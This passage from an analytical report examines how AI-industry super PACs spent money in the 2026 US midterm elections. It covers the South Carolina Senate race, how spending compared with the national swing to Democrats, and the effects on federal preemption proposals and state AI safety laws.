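Graham needed the help because her campaign had raised only $1.9 million by October 14, while her Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, had raised $24.2 million. The AI network spent more than twice as much on Graham as her campaign had raised. But money from a super PAC buys less television time than the same amount from a candidate, because stations must give candidates a discount before an election.

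Andrews made the network's support part of her case against Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." The attack website *Data Center Darline* (2026) linked to Andrews's campaign page and quoted Graham as saying "We have to have data centers." It told visitors to "follow the money" and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the super PAC's donors. Leading the Future's ads usually avoided drawing attention to AI and the donors, but in this race a well-funded opponent could do so.

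The website also claimed that one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill giving data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. That claim looks doubtful, because the articles the website linked to appear to concern the 2025 tax law, which passed a year before she took office.

The network spent about $4 million more after the website had criticized its first $1.1 million in spending. It evidently thought more ads were worth the criticism they would attract. Most polling averages in the final days put Graham slightly ahead. Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.6, a margin of 91,810 votes, and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998.

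### Why Graham ran behind other Republicans

The national swing to the Democrats can't fully explain Graham's defeat, because other Republicans on the same ballot won.

| South Carolina race | Republican margin in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secretary of state | +6.0 points |
| Governor | +4.5 points |
| Superintendent of education | +2.8 points |
| US Senate (Graham) | −4.5 points |

Trump carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. The other three Republicans won by an average of 4.4 points, so they shared roughly 14 points of Graham's decline relative to Trump. The remaining nine points or so were specific to her race. If she had done as well as the Republican candidate for governor, she would have kept the seat.

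Voters' doubts about her experience are probably the largest part of the explanation. In a runoff debate, she said that "national security is not my thing." In a *New York Times*/Siena poll in October, 51 percent of voters, including 18 percent of Republicans, said she lacked the right experience to be an effective senator. Andrews also raised far more money.

Data centers may also have hurt Graham. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported that the issue had divided the candidates and that some voters felt personally affected by it. But Andrews could have quoted Graham's own statements on the issue without mentioning the super PAC. The super PAC network's ads may well have gained Graham some votes while the attacks on its donors lost her others, and the result doesn't show which effect was larger.

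The money may have mattered more in the August runoff. Graham and Norman were tied in the last poll, and the winner would have changed if about 9,000 voters had switched sides. If the money helped Graham win, it may have hurt Republicans in November by giving them a less experienced candidate. But Norman might also have lost in November, since a July poll had him only one point ahead of Andrews.

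### How the network and its critics describe the record

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future responded to the election by calling its work a "multi-cycle effort" and saying that 2028 would reveal who really cared. The group has more than $20 million unspent, so it can afford to continue, but its response does not show whether its 2026 spending worked.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. Gage wrote that Leading the Future had lost all three competitive general elections it entered, backing Graham, Flint and Buckhout. That count is as misleading as the network's record in the primaries. The network spent its money for Buckhout on her primary, and its total for Flint barely changed after his primary. Of the three, only Graham received millions of dollars for a close general election. Sataua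 also counted Moskowitz's race in Florida among the most competitive, and the network's candidate won it.

Critics also doubted that the network caused Bores's defeat, its biggest primary success. One told Axios that Leading the Future had not celebrated the defeat because "they know they were not responsible for it." But the network may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as not wanting to antagonize Lasher.

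### Separating the money from the national swing

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In races that Gage and Sataua describe, a candidate's party predicted the outcome much better than support from either AI network did. All five Democrats in those races whom Leading the Future or Public First supported won: Moskowitz, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener. Of the nine Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First wanted stronger AI safeguards, but its Republicans did no better for its support.

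Comparing Republicans' results with Trump's in 2024 gives a rough idea of whether the network's candidates resisted the swing.

| Republican | Trump's margin in 2024 | Candidate's margin in 2026 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Donalds, Florida | 13.1 points | 1.4 points | 12 points |
| Chris Gober, Texas's 10th | About 20 points | 7.6 points | About 12 points |
| Tom Sell, Texas's 19th | 52 points | At least 39 points | At most 13 points |
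| Three other South Carolina Republicans, average | 18 points | 4.4 points | 14 points |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | 18 points | −4.5 points | 22 to 23 points |

Donalds, Gober and Sell lost about as much ground as the South Carolina Republicans whom the network had not supported. The difference of a point or two is too small to attribute to advertising, especially when comparing different states. The network also helped all three mainly before or during their primaries, so any effect would probably have faded by November. Gober and Sell won because their districts, unlike Flint's, were Republican enough for them to win despite the swing.

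Fairshake's experience in Ohio supports the same conclusion. Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, White reports, but he won. The industry spent over 50% more than in 2024, though 2026 was also a much better year for Democrats.

The swing is also the main reason to doubt that the groups campaigning against AI money changed who won. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed in April. The national swing favored his party, so it can't explain his defeat, and his race is a better test of whether opposition to AI money can cost a candidate votes. Still, a single race isn't enough to separate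 that effect from other reasons voters disliked him.

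## Whether the spending changed AI policy

By December 2026, Congress had not passed the law Leading the Future's donors wanted, which would override state AI laws. Three of the four states where the network first planned to work had enacted AI safety laws since its launch. The spending may still have softened some laws or discouraged others, and the new members it helped elect do not take office until January 2027.

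### How election spending could change a law

A super PAC can influence legislation even if it never changes who wins an election.

| Route | How it works | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Electing allies | A friendlier candidate wins because of the money | Narrow wins, then votes in Congress that the loser would not have cast |
| Gaining access | Legislators give the donors more of their time | Meetings, and bills that resemble the donors' proposals |
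| Deterrence | Legislators avoid positions that could make them the next target | Sponsors who drop or weaken their bills |

Deterrence is the hardest effect to detect, because a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. Access gained through the spending is hard to distinguish from access gained through ordinary lobbying. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the White House's chief science adviser and congressional leaders from both parties. As head of OpenAI, he could probably have had those meetings without any super PAC.

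Scholars who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about how much the AI money would matter. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, said it would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions on AI. Ian Vandewalker thought legislators might be afraid to cross the industry, and he expected winning candidates to support the policies of the groups that had backed them. Brian Roberts thought the committees were mostly electing "kindred spirits."

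These views differ less than they seem to. Spending that replaces an opponent of preemption with a supporter changes votes in Congress without changing anyone's mind. But the spending has to decide the election, and most of the network's winners were favorites. Roberts also said the effect on policy would depend on which party held the House and which committees the new members joined. Democrats won control of Congress, so the four Texans the network helped nominate will be first-term members of the minority party.

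Matt Sledge suggested a more modest aim in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The network may have wanted "a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws. This would help the donors block strict federal rules, but states would remain free to regulate unless Congress passed a law preempting them.

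### Research on donations and votes

Most research on this question concerns donations to candidates' own campaigns, which super PACs cannot make. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes away from what donors wanted. Legislators' own beliefs, their parties and their voters explained far more of how they voted.

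*Fifty Shades of Green* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2017) found a larger effect among House Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reform and later faced votes to weaken it. For every $100,000 that a member had received from the financial industry, the odds of breaking with the party's majority rose by about 14 percent. The members' original votes for the reform make fixed beliefs a less convincing explanation, but the industry may have given more to members it expected to switch.

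The evidence on access is stronger because it comes from an experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available to these attendees three to four times as often as to those described only as constituents.

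The network's money probably bought some attention from legislators, which matters most on questions where they have no firm view. In 2025, many members had no firm view on AI preemption. That was less true by late 2026, because voters had begun to care about AI.

### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

Supporters of preemption kept trying to pass it after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025, and an attempt to put it in the annual defense bill failed that December. The main proposals changed considerably.

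| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Threat of lawsuits and loss of federal money | None |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Override those that "impose undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
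| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of the largest developers twice a year |
| September 2026 | Senate talks | Override | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and federal power to block unsafe models |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order threatened to sue states over their AI laws or withhold money from them. By mid-June the White House had given no sign of having done either, according to Fortune (2026).

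The order is also the clearest case of a donor's ideas reaching federal policy, since a leaked draft drew on a memo from Andreessen Horowitz. But the super PAC network had spent only a few hundred thousand dollars on elections by then, so the firm's direct relationship with the White House is a much better explanation for the memo's influence than the network's spending.

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Fortune reported that important members of both parties had criticized it harshly.

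Leading the Future had announced its support for Obernolte in late May, days before he released the 269-page draft, so he is very unlikely to have written it in response. The network was rewarding a legislator who was already working on what it wanted, as Roberts would have predicted.

By September the Senate was discussing much stricter terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the proposal, the government could stop the release of certain advanced models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text.

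Cruz's role shows how much the debate had changed. In 2025 he led the effort to restrict state laws without replacing them with federal rules, but fourteen months later he was negotiating a bill that could keep a company from releasing its product.

The network's spending does not explain this change, which went against the light regulation its donors wanted. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that concern about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable had led to more bills and discussion. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported in June that the White House had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models, and that OpenAI now supported mandatory federal reviews of them. Public First's money may have contributed, but the group had spent only $20 million by July and had lost its most important race.

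Congress still did not act on AI. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but no quick path to a law. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance in the Senate's last week before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

The election made preemption without strong federal rules much less likely. In July the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party will lose control of the House agenda in January. Republicans will also be unable to pass preemption through a budget bill, as they tried in 2025. To pass any strict law, Democrats will need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

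A compromise would probably have to combine preemption with serious federal rules. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing," which doesn't rule out a bill that does both. The network's endorsements of Democrats may therefore be more valuable than its Republican primary wins, because Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair of the commission, would have more influence over an AI bill in a Democratic House than Chris Gober or Tom Sell.

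### Where the network's candidates stood

The candidates the network chose held very different views on AI law.

| Candidate | Network's support | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) | $259,000 | Co-wrote the draft with a three-year freeze on state laws |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | $511,025 | Wanted fewer regulations so the US could stay ahead of China |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | $202,539 | Co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act |
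| Byron Donalds (R) | $3 million to a state committee | Said states "need to lead" on AI rules |
| Val Hoyle (D) | $292,419 | Opposed preemption in the defense bill, later favored a "broad federal framework" |
| Yvette Clarke (D) | Endorsement and about $36,000 in mail | Organized against preemption in the defense bill |
| Sam Liccardo (D) | Endorsement | Would accept preemption only after federal protections |

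Only Obernolte and Steinmann were clearly close to the donors' original position. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) cited the money for Moran as a sign of how far the network had strayed from its mission. The network may simply have valued a good relationship with a safe incumbent more than his position on one bill.

The number of winners the network backed is therefore a poor estimate of how many votes it can rely on. Of the seven, only Hoyle clearly moved toward the network's language after an endorsement.

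### What the states did meanwhile

The network launched with plans to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. All but Ohio then enacted safety laws for the largest AI developers.

| State | Enacted | In force | Selected requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
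| New York | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It did so four months after Think Big spent $2.5 million in the state's congressional primaries. New York had opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act by November, The Paypers reported.

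The RAISE Act is the state law that the network most plausibly influenced. In the weeks after the network announced its campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that weakened the bill. She may have taken the threat into account. But the changes also brought the bill closer to California's law, which was a good reason to make them, and technology companies could lobby her directly.

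State legislators also faced money from Meta. A day after Leading the Future's announcement, Meta announced a super PAC for state races in California, and it soon added a national one, according to Future Caucus. Meta said it was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars on each. If state legislators feared the industry, Meta may have been as much the cause as Leading the Future, which spent little on state races outside Florida.

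Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Fortune that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some by Republicans. This is fairly weak evidence against widespread deterrence, because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills fail. The Illinois law is stronger evidence because a majority in each chamber had to vote for it.

### Whether legislators feared becoming the next target

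The best-documented fear among state legislators was about the White House's reaction. In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Republicans in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but worried about angering the Trump administration. In Florida, too, the administration contacted the House speaker to discourage an AI bill. Because the White House and the network both wanted to limit state laws, a Republican's decision to drop a bill might look like the network's success when the president was the reason.

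The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop a bill that would have required more transparency from AI companies, Axios reported. Fiefia refused. He criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" in his campaign for the state Senate, won on June 23 and said he would keep working on AI.

Other politicians brought up the spending to attack it. Senator Bernie Sanders objected to it in his June meeting with Altman, and Bores made it a central theme of his campaign. Legislators who admitted to dropping a bill because of the network are much harder to find. That is weak evidence that none dropped a bill for that reason, because few politicians would want to admit it.

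The network's threat became less credible after the Bores race. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico in June that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. It didn't attack anyone else before November. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, said politicians no longer seemed to fear Leading the Future, which had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force."

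Calvin wanted this to be true, and Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Politico that advocates of regulation were trying to spin a defeat. Legislators introduced more bills in 2026, and Illinois passed a law that went further than New York's. So the first attack did not scare other legislators into silence, which would have made a second unnecessary.

Bores's defeat may have made Congress less friendly to the industry. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. The winner, Micah Lasher, supported a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin.

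### Refusals, attacks and Altman's verdict

The clearest refusal came from Liccardo, who accepted the network's endorsement but not its money and was in no danger of losing. In South Carolina's close Senate race, Annie Andrews used the network's support to attack Darline Graham.

Tom Barrett, the Republican incumbent in Michigan's Seventh District, voted for preemption, which would stop states from regulating AI, and the vote may have hurt him. He lost to Will Lawrence, a Democrat who campaigned on holding AI companies accountable. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by *In These Times*, credits Lawrence's win to this platform. Its writers work with Make the Road Action, which canvassed voters in the area, so they had direct contact with voters but also an interest in this explanation. Barrett held a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats and might have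 lost anyway.

The same article says Leading the Future pulled back shortly before the election because it feared its support would hurt candidates. That explanation does not fit its October spending on Graham.

Voters also made some policy directly in November, when they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reported. These results probably matter more to legislators than any super PAC's record, because voters were deciding only on data centers. They are weaker evidence of what voters think about safety rules for AI models, which were not on those ballots.

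Altman had already said, in an interview published on October 5, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026) reported the remark under the headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, which went well beyond what Altman said.

Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Five days earlier, news had come out that Greg Brockman would not give a second $25 million, and many OpenAI employees disliked the company's association with the network. Altman's remark is better evidence that the network was losing support within the industry than that its ads had failed. The investor Ron Conway also regretted his donation to Think Big, according to an aide quoted by Hashim and Irwin.

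### The network's plans and remaining money

Leading the Future had softened its public position before the election. After the Bores race, Josh Vlasto said the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." After its losses in November, the group looked ahead to 2028.

Leading the Future had about $20 million left, enough for another campaign the size of the one against Bores and several smaller ones, but it would need new donations to repeat its 2026 spending. It reported no donations in the third quarter of 2026, and it is unclear whether the Brockmans will give again. Andreessen and Horowitz could make up the shortfall themselves.

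Hashim expected the network to regroup around a more partisan plan for 2028, which would make it easier to raise money from Republicans but harder to influence a Democratic Congress. His forecasts deserve some caution. In mid-October he also doubted that the network would make any big moves before the election, but it then spent millions of dollars more, much of it on Graham.

The next test will probably come in the states, where Build American AI planned to expand its data center campaign as legislatures prepared bills for 2027. The nonprofit had more than twice as much money in August as the super PAC had left in November.
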